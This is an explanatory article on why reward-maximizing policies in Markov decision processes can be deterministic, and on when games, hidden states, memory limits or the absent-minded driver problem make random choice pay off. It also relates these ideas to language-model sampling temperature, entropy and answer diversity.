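# Why reward maximization favors deterministic policies and when games require mixed strategies

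## Policies, rewards, games and diversity: the basic ideas

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves its choices by trying actions and receiving rewards. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Both fields study the best way to act, but they differ on the role of chance. A single decision-maker in a fixed, fully visible environment never needs to act at random, while a player whose opponent can learn and respond often does.

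A route planner is an example of a single decision-maker. If the roads and traffic are the same every morning, it can give the same fastest route every morning, and occasionally choosing a slower road only adds time. A football goalkeeper facing a penalty has an opponent who can adapt. The ball travels too fast for the keeper to wait and see where it goes, so keeper and kicker in effect choose a side at the same moment. If the keeper always dives left, kickers will soon learn to shoot to the other side every time.

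### Policies and rewards

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A *deterministic policy* always takes the same action in the same situation. A *stochastic policy* gives more than one action a positive probability in at least one situation. Lambert's introductory book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a thermostat that turns the heater on with probability 1 below 70°F and with probability 0 otherwise. The heater switches on and off as the temperature changes, but the policy is deterministic because it always takes the same action at any given temperature. If the thermostat turned the heater on with probability 0.9 at 69°F, its policy would be stochastic.

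The *expected reward* of a policy is its average reward, with each outcome weighted by its probability under the policy. Suppose the route planner's reward is minus the travel time in minutes. A policy that takes a 20-minute road with probability 0.7 and a 30-minute road with probability 0.3 has an expected reward of −23. Always taking the 20-minute road gives −20.

Most decisions come in sequences, and the standard model for these is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. The lecture notes *The Fundamental Theorem* define it with five ingredients: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The goal is to maximize the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ at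 the second, and so on. For the route planner, the state is the junction, the action is the turn, and the reward is minus the minutes on the next stretch of road. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the driver got there. An MDP can include chance events, such as a level crossing that is closed one time in five, as long as their probabilities stay fixed. An *optimal policy* earns the highest possible expected total from every starting state.

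### Games

In an MDP no part of the environment adjusts itself to beat the agent. In a *zero-sum game* the other player has every reason to, since one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. A penalty kick fits the description if a goal counts as +1 for the kicker and −1 for the keeper, and anything else as 0 for both. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Data*, a set of slides for their game theory course, give scoring rates from 1,417 professional kicks, simplified to two sides:

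| | Keeper dives left | Keeper dives right |
|---|---|---|
| Kicker shoots left | 58% | 95% |
| Kicker shoots right | 93% | 70% |

A *pure strategy* is a complete plan of play that doesn't involve chance, such as a goalkeeper always diving left. In poker, a pure strategy has to specify a move for every hand and every sequence of bets. A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over pure strategies, such as diving left with probability 0.4. The two terms correspond to deterministic and stochastic policies, respectively.

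A *best response* is a strategy that earns the most against a given strategy of the opponent. Against a keeper who always dives left, the best response is to shoot right, which scores 93% of the time. This best response is pure because, once the keeper's strategy is fixed, the kicker faces an ordinary single-agent problem and gains nothing by randomizing. But the keeper can respond too. If the kicker always shoots right, the keeper dives right and the scoring rate drops to 70%. The kicker then switches to the left and scores 95% of the time, the keeper follows and brings the rate down to 58%, and the cycle repeats.

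A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, in which nobody gains by changing only their own. In the table, one player can always gain by switching sides, so no pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium. In equilibrium, the keeper dives left about 42% of the time and the kicker shoots left about 38% of the time (the method comes later, with matching pennies). Against that keeper, a shot to either side scores just under 80% of the time, so the kicker gains nothing by favoring one. Real players seem to come close to this. *Professionals play minimax* (Palacios-Huerta, 2003), the study behind the table, found that players' success rates were statistically the same whichever side they chose, and that their choices showed no dependence from one kick to the next.

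The *exploitability* of a strategy is how much more a best-responding opponent gains against it than against an equilibrium strategy. The keeper who always dives left concedes 93% of the time instead of just under 80%, so his exploitability is about 13 percentage points. A keeper who chooses sides by tossing a fair coin does much better, but his exploitability is still about 2 points, because a kicker who notices this can shoot right and score 81.5% of the time. To avoid being exploited, the keeper has to randomize with the right probabilities.

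*StratFormer* (2026), a paper on modeling opponents in games with hidden information, explains that an equilibrium strategy is safe in the worst case but may win less than it could against a weak opponent. A best response takes full advantage of the opponent's weaknesses, but can become highly exploitable if the guess about the opponent is wrong. For example, a kicker who always shoots right because the keeper dives left can be exploited once the keeper stops diving left.

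### A language model as a policy

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before each token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Lambert treats the model as a policy, with the prompt as the state and the whole answer as the action. The answer receives a single reward and the episode ends, since the next prompt comes from a dataset and does not depend on what the model wrote. The MDP therefore has only one step, which makes it a bandit problem. The policy is π(y|x), the probability of answer y given prompt x, and it equals the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) instead treats each token as an action and the prompt plus the text so far as the state. Both versions describe the same model, but whole answers are the more convenient unit for studying how many different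 answers a model can give.

A setting called the *sampling temperature* partly determines how random the answers are. In the usual definition, given in *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025), a temperature of t raises each token's probability to the power 1/t and then rescales the results to sum to 1. For example, if three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, temperature 1 leaves these unchanged. At temperature 2 they become roughly 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, and at temperature 0.5 roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At temperature 0 the top token gets probability 1, which is called greedy decoding.

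The same trained network is a stochastic policy at temperature 1 and a deterministic policy at temperature 0. The network computes the same probabilities either way, and any randomness comes afterwards, from the software that picks the tokens. Training changes the probabilities themselves. Raising the temperature only flattens the distribution that training produced, which makes nonsense more likely along with sensible alternatives.

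### Randomness and diversity

*Diversity* is how many meaningfully different good answers or plans a policy produces. It is distinct from randomness. A policy can have either without the other, so making it more random does not necessarily make it more diverse.

A deterministic policy can be diverse. Ask a model at temperature 0 for ten names for a café and it will return the same ten names every time, but there are ten of them. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gacha Decoding*, provide numbers for this. They put open-ended chat questions to GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with public weights, and scored 128 responses per question with the Vendi score, roughly the effective number of distinct answers, after throwing out the poor ones. Ordinary random sampling at temperature 1 scored 2.41. Asking the model for lists of answers under greedy decoding, with no randomness in the choice of tokens,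 scored 4.71. (The trick has limits: for short stories the greedy lists mostly degenerated into nonsense and scored 0.06.)

Their own method goes further. The model lists options for one decision, such as the setting of a story, and an outside random number generator picks one. The model then lists options for the next decision based on that pick, and repeats this until the plan is complete and it writes the story. On the chat questions, this method scored 10.08 at temperature 1 and 9.62 under greedy decoding. Under greedy decoding the model is a deterministic policy, but it meets a different situation each time because the random picks change its prompt. The experiment shows that the randomness need not come from the model's own probabilities, but not that repeated runs can vary without randomness, since the system as a whole is still random.

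Conversely, a stochastic policy can vary only the wording of a single idea. When Geng and colleagues raised the temperature to 3 and 5, restricting each choice to the 10 or 20 most likely tokens, the chat score never rose above 3.46, and the score for stories fell from 5.25 to as little as 0.03 as the text lost its coherence. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*) sampled 750 answers from 15 models at temperature 1 to the request "Write a metaphor about time". The wording varied, but 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. Much of the remaining variety came from 132 answers that offered several metaphors. Among the 617 that gave only one, the effective number of comparisons was 1.86, against 6.23 for the full set.

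The standard measure of randomness is *entropy*, H = −Σ p ln p, summed over all possible answers. It describes how evenly a policy spreads its probability, and it is zero for a deterministic policy and highest when every answer is equally likely. Entropy ignores what the answers mean, so it can miss the difference between ten different ideas and ten phrasings of one idea. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives an example. Asked for the capital of France, one model answers "Paris", "Rome" or "London" with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Another answers "Paris", "It's Paris" or "London" with the same three probabilities. Both have an entropy of 0.94, although the second model names Paris with probability 0.9. The paper proposes merging answers that imply each other and computing the entropy over the merged groups. This *semantic entropy* is still 0.94 for the first model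 but drops to 0.33 for the second.

Merging accounts for paraphrase, but the list of café names still has zero entropy on either measure if the model returns the same list each time.

Entropy is still a usable rough guide to diversity of meaning. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) reports a strong positive association between entropy per token and diversity of meaning, but this correlation does not mean that adding randomness by hand will increase diversity. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), an experiment with models that build on each other's output, intermediate temperatures generally produced more movement in meaning within a run than either greedy decoding or the highest temperature.

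Some measures of diversity can also make answers look more alike than they are. Many studies turn each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and count two answers as alike if their embeddings are close together. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, found that one model's answers to the same open-ended question had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases, even with random sampling. Schaeffer and colleagues then checked pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in reply to the same prompt, and found that 20% to 32% of those pairs also exceeded 0.8. Some of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same question, but not all of it, since the original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often.

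### Three claims about reward and determinism

Someone who says that maximizing reward leads to deterministic policies could mean any of these:

1. Some optimal policy is deterministic.
2. Every optimal policy is deterministic.
3. Training ends at a deterministic policy.

*The Fundamental Theorem* proves that every MDP with finitely many states and actions has an optimal deterministic policy. This does not hold for the goalkeeper, because a keeper who always picks the same side concedes more than the equilibrium rate once kickers notice.

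The claim that every optimal policy is deterministic is much stronger, and ties are enough to make it false. If two roads both take 20 minutes and no road is faster, a driver who tosses a coin between them loses no time. According to the lecture notes, ties can be extremely common, because copying any best action under a new name creates another action that is equally good. Language is full of such copies. For example, a checker that awards 1 point for the right capital will accept both "Paris" and "It's Paris", so a model can split its probability between them in any proportion and still get the full point.

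Theorems about optimal policies can't establish whether training ends at a deterministic policy, because that depends on the learning algorithm. A training run may stop long before it reaches an optimum, or include a penalty that keeps the probabilities spread out. It may also drift to one of several equally good answers even though the reward doesn't favor it. Geng and colleagues note that the training which makes models more capable often lowers their entropy as a side effect. This reduction need not make the policy deterministic.

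Arguments about language models often treat one of these claims as if it implied another. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) argues that rewards for single answers make it optimal to repeat one best answer "and thereby select for collapse". Repeating one best answer is optimal under such a reward, but when several answers share the top score, spreading probability over all of them is equally good, so the reward alone does not explain why a trained model would keep only one.

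## Slot machines and mazes: why a fixed environment needs no random choice

A choice between two slot machines shows why an optimal policy can be deterministic. Suppose one machine pays 0.5 per play on average and the other 0.6, and a gambler picks the better one with probability p. The expected reward per play is 0.5(1 − p) + 0.6p, or 0.5 + 0.1p. This is a straight line in p, so its maximum between 0 and 1 is at an endpoint, in this case p = 1. The gambler therefore earns the most on average by always playing the better machine, even though its payouts are random.

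With three machines, the possible policies form a triangle. Each corner is a policy that always plays the same machine, and every other point is a mixture. The expected reward is p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + p₃r₃, where pᵢ is the probability of playing machine i and rᵢ is its average payout. This is a weighted average of the rᵢ, so it can't exceed the largest one, and the gambler can reach that maximum by always playing the machine with the highest average payout. The same argument works for any finite number of machines.

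A maze is harder to analyze because a choice at one junction affects which junctions come later, and the agent may return to the same junction many times. The expected reward is therefore no longer linear in the probabilities. The conclusion still holds, but it needs a different proof.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem applies to a Markov decision process that meets five conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions.
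- The discount factor γ is below 1.
- The agent sees the current state.
- The rewards and the transition probabilities stay fixed.
- The agent maximizes the expected sum of a single reward, with no other limits to respect.

Under these conditions, some deterministic policy that looks only at the current state earns the highest possible expected total from every starting state. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, credit Bellman and Dreyfus (1959) with the result that one policy can be best from all starting states at once. (The next section covers agents that can't see the state or must stay within a spending limit, for whom random choice can pay.)

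The proof in *The Fundamental Theorem* starts with policies that choose by looking only at the current state. Let v(s) be the most that any such policy can earn starting from state s. The *action value* q(s, a) is what the agent gets by taking action a once and doing as well as possible afterwards:

q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states.

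If a policy chooses at random in state s, its expected total is a weighted average, over the actions, of the immediate reward plus whatever the policy earns later. It can't earn more than v later, so its total is at most the weighted average of the action values, which can't exceed the largest of them. This is true of every policy, so v(s) is at most the largest q(s, a).

It remains to find a policy that does this well. Consider the deterministic policy that takes an action with the largest action value in every state, picking any one of them if several tie. Suppose an agent follows it for one step and then receives a lump sum of v(s′), where s′ is the state it has reached. In expectation it gets the largest action value, which is at least v(s) because of the previous step. If it puts off the lump sum by one more step, it again gets at least as much, by the same reasoning applied at s′. After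 k steps the lump sum counts for only γᵏ of its size, which shrinks toward zero, so in the limit the agent has only the policy's own rewards. The deterministic policy therefore earns at least v(s) from every state. No policy in the comparison earns more, so this one is optimal, and

v(s) = maxₐ q(s, a).

This is the *Bellman optimality equation*. The proof uses discounting so that the lump sum shrinks toward zero, and it uses the finite number of actions so that a largest action value exists. If an agent could choose any whole number a = 1, 2, 3, … and receive a reward of 1 − 1/a, no action would be best, because a larger number would always give a higher reward.

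### A maze with two states

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9. In state 1, staying gives a reward of 1, while leaving gives 0 and takes the agent to state 2. State 2 gives a reward of 2 at every step forever, which is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, so leaving at once is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18. Staying for one step and then leaving is worth 1 + 0.9 × 18 = 17.2, so the best policy leaves immediately.

Now let the agent leave with probability p on each visit to state 1, and call the value of this policy V. With probability 1 − p it collects 1 and faces the same situation a step later. With probability p it gets 18. So V = (1 − p)(1 + 0.9V) + 18p, which gives

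V = (1 + 17p) / (0.1 + 0.9p).

| Probability of leaving, p | Value, V |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 14.2 |
| 0.5 | 17.3 |
| 1 | 18 |

The value rises until p = 1, and it follows a curve because p applies again on every visit. An agent that tosses a fair coin once, and always leaves on the next step if it stayed, gets the average of 17.2 and 18, which is 17.6. An agent that tosses the coin on every visit may stay several times in a row, which lowers its value to 17.3.

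If the agent has only a fixed number of steps, the best action can depend on how many are left. With two steps to go in this maze, staying twice yields 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 and leaving yields 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the agent should stay. With three steps to go, leaving yields 3.42 and staying yields at most 2.71, so the agent should leave. The best policy changes with time but involves no chance. Mansour (1999) states that, for a fixed number of steps, the best policy that can randomize and remember everything does no better than the best deterministic policy without memory of the past.

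### Frequencies instead of probabilities

The curve in the example becomes a straight line when a policy is described by how often it takes each action rather than how likely it is to take it. Let x be the expected number of times the agent stays in state 1 and y the expected number of times it leaves, with an event at step t counting as 0.9ᵗ. Every visit to state 1 is either the start or follows a decision to stay, so x + y = 1 + 0.9x, which gives y = 1 − 0.1x. Each departure leads to 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 9 discounted visits to state 2, so the total reward is x + 2 × 9y = 18 − 0.8x. This is linear in x, which ranges from 0 to 10, and the two ends are the deterministic policies of leaving at once and staying forever. The coin-tossing agent has x = 0.91, which again gives 17.3.

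Mathematicians call these discounted frequencies *occupancy measures*. In any finite MDP, each state contributes one linear balance equation like the one above, and no frequency can be negative. The achievable frequencies therefore form a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners. Finding the best policy means maximizing a linear function over that shape, which is a linear program, and as with the slot machines, the maximum occurs at a corner.

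The corners are the deterministic policies. To see why, suppose a policy chooses at random between two actions in some state that it visits. Its frequencies are then a weighted average of the frequencies of two other policies, which differ from it only in that state. A point that lies between two other points of the shape can't be a corner. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses this argument for problems that count long-run average cost instead of discounted reward, and also proves the converse, that every deterministic policy is a corner. Piunovskiy and Zhang (2023), in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery*, show that corners still come from deterministic policies in a large class of problems with infinitely many states and no discounting, as long as the frequencies are finite. (The "cemetery"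 is a state that the process can never leave.)

The proof of the theorem has so far compared only policies without memory, but frequencies also extend it to policies that remember their whole past. A memoryless policy can match how often such a policy takes each action in each state by choosing the actions in each state in the same proportions. Reward depends only on these frequencies, so the two policies earn the same, and memory gives no advantage.

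A maze with 20 junctions and four directions at each has 4²⁰ corners, or about 1.1 trillion deterministic policies. An algorithm can avoid checking them one by one by starting with any guess at v(s) for each state and repeatedly replacing it with the largest action value calculated from the current guesses. Each round shrinks the largest possible error to γ times its previous size.

### Ties

When actions tie, as with the two equally fast roads, random policies can be optimal too. The two-state maze has a tie if the discount factor is 0.5. Staying forever is then worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 and leaving is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2, so every value of p gives 2.

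A policy is optimal from every state if and only if it gives positive probability only to actions with the largest action value in each state. It can divide the probability among those actions in any way, so an optimal policy has to be deterministic only if every state has a single best action. Then any randomness in a state the agent reaches lowers its expected return.

Randomness is also easy to remove from an optimal policy. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024), a paper about a designer who sets rewards to steer another agent, shows that if an optimal policy chooses randomly among actions, keeping any one of those actions in each state leaves the policy optimal.

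Two options that give the agent the same reward can still differ in value to someone else. In one of that paper's examples, the agent chooses between two paths, and the designer gains 1 if the agent takes the first and nothing if it takes the second. The designer can add a bonus to the first path. A bonus of exactly 1 makes the paths equally good for the agent, so it may take either, and the designer may gain nothing. With any bonus above 1, the agent takes the first path.

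Mixing optimal policies is less safe when the goal is the long-run average reward per step. Ortner, in *Combinations and Mixtures of Optimal Policies in Unichain Markov Decision Processes*, proves that every such mixture is optimal if each policy can get from any state to any other. He also gives a two-state example where this condition fails. In each state, the agent can either stay and earn 1, or jump, which earns 0 and lands it in one of the two states at random. A policy that stays in state 1 and jumps from state 2 averages 1, because it soon reaches state 1 and stays there, and a few zeros at the start don't affect a long-run average. A policy that stays in state 2 and jumps from state 1 also averages 1. But combining the two jumps gives a policy that jumps forever and earns 0. This can't happen with discounting, because an early zero then lowers the total, so jumping is no longer optimal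 in either state.

### Exploration and the final policy

The gambler has to find out which machine pays more before the theorem is useful. One common way is to play the machine with the better record 90% of the time and pick a machine by coin toss otherwise. The gambler then keeps learning about both machines, but plays the worse one at least 5% of the time, which lowers the average payout by 0.005 per play. Once the gambler knows which machine is better, there is no reason to keep playing the other. An agent can use randomness to explore while it learns, but its final policy doesn't have to be random.

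Exploration doesn't need randomness either. Under the *upper confidence bound* (UCB) rule, the gambler adds a bonus to each machine's average payout so far and plays the machine with the highest total. A common version of the bonus is √(2 ln t / n), where t is the total number of plays so far and n is the number on that machine. Suppose that after 100 plays, machine A has averaged 0.5 over 90 plays and machine B has averaged 0.45 over 10. The bonuses are 0.32 and 0.96, so the totals are 0.82 and 1.41, and the gambler plays B. B's bonus shrinks as the gambler plays it, and the gambler eventually returns to A unless B proves better. If ties are broken in a fixed way, the same record of plays and payouts always leads to the same choice.

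The theorem can even apply to exploration. Suppose each play either wins or loses, the gambler has a fixed number of plays, and the gambler starts with definite probabilities for how good each machine might be. Treating the record of wins and losses as the state makes the problem an ordinary MDP with finitely many states, so some deterministic rule for exploring is optimal.

Many training methods use random policies for a separate, technical reason. Agarwal and colleagues note that policy gradient methods use them to make the policy differentiable. These methods improve a policy through small adjustments, such as raising an action's probability from 0.50 to 0.51, whereas a deterministic policy can only switch from one action to another.

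### The pull of learning when rewards differ

Whether such training ends at a deterministic policy depends on how the adjustments work. In the usual *softmax* setup, each action has a score θ, and its probability is proportional to e^θ. Plain policy gradient moves the scores in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. *Natural* policy gradient measures the size of a step by the change in the probabilities rather than in the scores.

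For slot machines, natural policy gradient with very small steps follows the *replicator equation*, which biologists use for competing populations. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, build a learning algorithm on it. If π(a) is the probability of action a, r(a) its average reward and r̄ the average reward of the whole policy, the equation is

dπ(a)/dt = π(a) [r(a) − r̄].

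An action's probability grows if the action does better than the policy's average and shrinks if it does worse. Dividing by π(a) shows that ln π(a) grows at the rate r(a) − r̄. For two actions a and b, subtracting one rate from the other cancels r̄:

d/dt ln[π(a)/π(b)] = r(a) − r(b).

The log of the odds therefore grows at a constant rate equal to the reward gap. With machines that pay 0.6 and 0.5, the odds after t units of time are e^(0.1t) times the starting odds. From an even start, the probability of choosing the better machine is 73% after 10 units and 99.3% after 50. After 100 units the odds are e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1. A smaller gap has the same effect but takes longer. With no gap, the equation leaves the odds unchanged. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that plain policy gradient does change them, which the later section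 on checkable answers covers.

Real training happens in discrete steps. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) explains that each step of natural policy gradient multiplies an action's probability by e^(ηA), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Here η is the step size and A is the action's *advantage*, its value minus the policy's average. With η = 1, one step multiplies the odds of choosing the better machine over the other by about 1.105, and a hundred steps multiply them by about 22,000. With a large enough η, a single step puts nearly all the probability on the action with the highest advantage.

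The same rule works in a maze if action values under the current policy replace payouts. In the two-state example, leaving is worth 18 and staying is worth 1 + 0.9V. The gap is 8 if the agent almost never leaves and narrows to 0.8 as it comes to leave almost every time. Leaving is always worth more, so the odds in favor of it keep growing.

The policy approaches a deterministic one but never reaches it. Multiplying a positive probability by a positive number can't give zero, so, as *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient* (2026) points out, a policy that starts with equal probabilities gives every action some probability after any finite number of steps. A deterministic softmax policy would need an infinite difference between scores. At 22,000 to 1, though, the policy is hard to tell from a deterministic one in practice.

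Plain policy gradient is slower. Hennes and colleagues show that it makes each score grow at the rate π(a)[r(a) − r̄], which has an extra factor of π(a). *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) likewise finds that plain gradient ascent resembles the replicator equation but doesn't match it exactly. For the two slot machines, solving the equations from an even start gives odds of only about 15 to 1 after 100 units of time. The difference is much larger from a bad start. From odds of 1,000 to 1 against the better machine, the natural gradient reaches even odds in 69 units, while the plain gradient needs about 5,070 because it barely changes the score of a rarely chosen action. Similarly, the guarantees in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) get weaker the lower the probability of the best action has fallen during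 training.

A nearly deterministic policy can therefore be slow to recover if the environment changes. Hennes and colleagues tested this with a guessing game in which the learner wins 1 for matching a coin and loses 1 otherwise. The coin shows heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest, whatever the learner does. They measured the *regret*, which is how much less the learner earns than the best fixed choice would have earned. The regret of plain policy gradient grew roughly as the square root of the number of rounds. When they added a third action that always loses, the regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds. An algorithm called Hedge, which makes the same multiplicative updates as natural policy gradient in this game, had regret that stayed constant as the number of rounds grew.

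These calculations assume that the learner knows the exact average rewards. A real gambler sees only individual payouts, and a few lucky wins on the worse machine can push the policy in the wrong direction. If the steps are large, the learner may then play the better machine so rarely that it takes a long time to discover the mistake. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) analyzes plain policy gradient with noisy rewards in continuous time, and *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026) extends the analysis to separate steps. The second paper guarantees low regret only for small learning rates. For two machines with a gap of 0.1 and 10,000 plays, its condition is a rate below about 0.00008. Larger rates may also work, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

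Noise can also keep a policy away from the corners. Fabbricatore and Palyulin (2022), in *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning*, studied natural policy gradient on two machines with noisy payouts. To a close approximation, the average change in the probability x of playing machine 1 is the sum of two terms. The first is the replicator term αx(1 − x)(r₁ − r₂), where α is the learning rate. The second is proportional to α²(1 − 2x) and pushes x back toward one half, much as mutation keeps a rare gene from disappearing. Halving the learning rate halves the first term but cuts the second to a quarter, so with small steps the first term dominates and the policy tends toward the better machine.

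## Single agents that gain from random choice: limited memory and spending limits

An agent with no opponent can still gain from random choice if one of the theorem's conditions fails. One condition is that the agent sees the current state. This fails in a maze whose junctions look alike, and it fails in a similar way when the agent forgets where it has been. Another condition is that the agent maximizes reward under no other constraint, which fails when there is a limit on its average spending.

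### Cells that look alike

A standard textbook example is a corridor of three cells, with the goal just past the third. The agent starts in the first cell, can go left or right, and gets a reward of −1 per step until it reaches the goal. In the first and third cells, the actions work as named, except that going left in the first cell runs into a wall and leaves the agent where it is. In the middle cell they are reversed, so "right" moves the agent left and "left" moves it right. An agent that could see which cell it was in would choose right, left, right and reach the goal in three steps.

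Now suppose the cells look identical and the agent remembers nothing. It can only choose a single probability p of going right, which applies in all three cells. Both deterministic policies fail, because an agent that always goes left stays at the wall, and one that always goes right moves back and forth between the first two cells forever.

Any p strictly between 0 and 1 gets the agent to the goal eventually. If T₁, T₂ and T₃ are the expected numbers of steps from each cell, then

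T₁ = 1 + pT₂ + (1 − p)T₁
T₂ = 1 + pT₁ + (1 − p)T₃
T₃ = 1 + (1 − p)T₂

and solving for the first cell gives T₁ = (4 − 2p) / (p(1 − p)).

| Probability of going right, p | Expected steps to the goal |
|---|---|
| 0 | never arrives |
| 0.05 | 82.1 |
| 0.5 | 12 |
| 0.59 | 11.7 |
| 0.95 | 44.2 |
| 1 | never arrives |

The minimum is at p = 2 − √2, or about 0.59. The example has no discounting, but randomness would still help if it did. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that never arrives gets a total of −10, and any agent that might arrive gets more.

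The two-state maze also had a curve in p, but its maximum was at an endpoint. The agent could choose a separate probability for each state there, whereas here it must use the same probability in three cells. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay, 2015) describes the difference geometrically. The average reward is still linear in how often the agent takes each action in each state. But the frequencies that a memoryless agent can achieve no longer have to form a shape with flat sides, because the agent must use the same probabilities wherever it sees the same thing. The best achievable frequencies can then be far from those of every deterministic policy.

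### How much randomness a memoryless agent needs

Montúfar and colleagues also show that a limited amount of randomness is enough. An observation is ambiguous if it can come from more than one state. A deterministic policy uses one action per observation. With u ambiguous observations and m actions, some optimal memoryless policy gives positive probability to at most u(m − 1) extra actions in total across all observations. The corridor has one ambiguous observation and two actions, so the bound is one extra action, which is what the best policy uses.

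Their example is a maze in which the agent sees only the walls around it. Two cells look the same, and an agent that always makes the same choice there goes in a loop and never reaches the reward, so it should choose randomly between east and west. The maze has ten observations, two of them ambiguous, and four actions. The bound is therefore 6 extra actions, compared with 30 for a policy that randomizes over everything. The researchers trained five families of policies on this maze, with between 2 and 30 adjustable parameters. The family with 23 parameters learned best, ahead of the family with all 30.

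*Uncertainty and Stochasticity of Optimal Policies*, by Montúfar, Rauh and Ay, later gave a separate bound for each observation. If an observation can come from at most k states, the agent never needs to randomize over more than k actions after seeing it, so it needs only one action when the observation identifies the state.

Sometimes the best memoryless policy must randomize among all k actions. An example in the 2015 paper can be pictured as four identical doors, one of them unlocked. The agent earns 1 for trying the unlocked door and −1 for trying any other. After a success, a new unlocked door is chosen at random, but after a failure nothing changes. An agent that always tries door 1 will eventually find it locked and fail on every try after that, so its long-run average is −1. An agent that picks among all four doors with equal probability succeeds a quarter of the time and averages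 −0.5, which is the best a memoryless agent can do.

Hidden information alone wouldn't make randomness useful here. If the unlocked door changed at random after every attempt, always trying door 1 would also succeed a quarter of the time. Montúfar, Rauh and Ay identify two conditions that lead to random optimal policies: the reward depends on a variable hidden from the agent, and the agent's actions influence that variable. They note that games meet both conditions, since a player can't see the opponent's strategy and the opponent adapts to the player's.

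Montúfar and colleagues explain that an action may be excellent in one state and catastrophic in another that looks the same, so the agent may prefer a cautious action that it would never choose if it could tell the states apart. The random policy therefore shouldn't be thought of as a weighted mixture of what the agent would do if it knew the state.

### What memory changes

The corridor agent doesn't need to toss a coin if it can remember its last action. It can start by going right and then always choose the opposite of its last action, which takes it to the goal in three steps. Memory also helps with the doors. An agent that tries them in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 and then starts again needs 2.5 attempts per success on average instead of 4, so its average reward rises from −0.5 to −0.2.

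An agent with memory can also work out where it probably is. Its *belief state* is the probability of each hidden state given everything it has seen and done. Suppose the corridor agent is equally likely to start in any of the three cells and can observe only whether it has reached the goal. It first goes right, which takes it to the goal if it started in the third cell. Otherwise, it is now in the first or second cell with equal probability. It then goes left and right. If it still hasn't reached the goal, it must be in the second cell, and another left and right take it there. This deterministic plan takes 1, 3 or 5 steps depending on the starting cell, with an average of 3. The best memoryless policy averages about 8.9 steps with the same random start.

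In a *partially observable* Markov decision process, or POMDP, the agent can't fully see the state. It updates its belief about the state after each action and observation, and the current belief is all it needs to predict what comes next. Treating beliefs as states therefore turns the problem into an ordinary MDP, in which the agent can choose an action with the largest action value for its current belief.

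Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, explain why an agent that remembers everything loses nothing by being deterministic. Instead of choosing randomly at each step, such an agent could randomly draw one complete deterministic plan before it starts, with probabilities that lead to the same behavior (Kuhn's theorem from game theory). Its expected reward is then a weighted average of the plans' expected rewards, so at least one plan does as well as the average, and the agent can follow that plan.

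Many practical agents can use only part of their history, such as the last few observations. Sinha and Mahajan show that a summary of the past is good enough if it predicts the next reward, and its own next value, as well as the full history does. A short window of observations often fails this test, and a random policy can then do better than a deterministic one. In an example from *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (2024), an agent with no memory can't distinguish three states and does best by choosing one of its two actions with probability about 0.39.

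### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a driver in a bar planning his trip home. To get home, he has to take the second highway exit, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a dangerous area and is worth 0. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look the same, and he knows that when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed another.

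Without chance, he can plan either to exit or to continue whenever he comes to an exit. The first plan earns 0 and the second earns 1, and neither can take him home. Now let him continue with probability p each time. He gets home if he continues once and then exits, which has probability p(1 − p), and he reaches the motel with probability p². His expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The maximum is at p = 2/3, where he earns 4/3. A fair coin earns 1.25.

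He has to make a new random choice at each exit, because he can get home only by acting differently at two exits that he can't tell apart. If he tossed a coin in the bar and followed the result at both exits, he would earn some average of 0 and 1.

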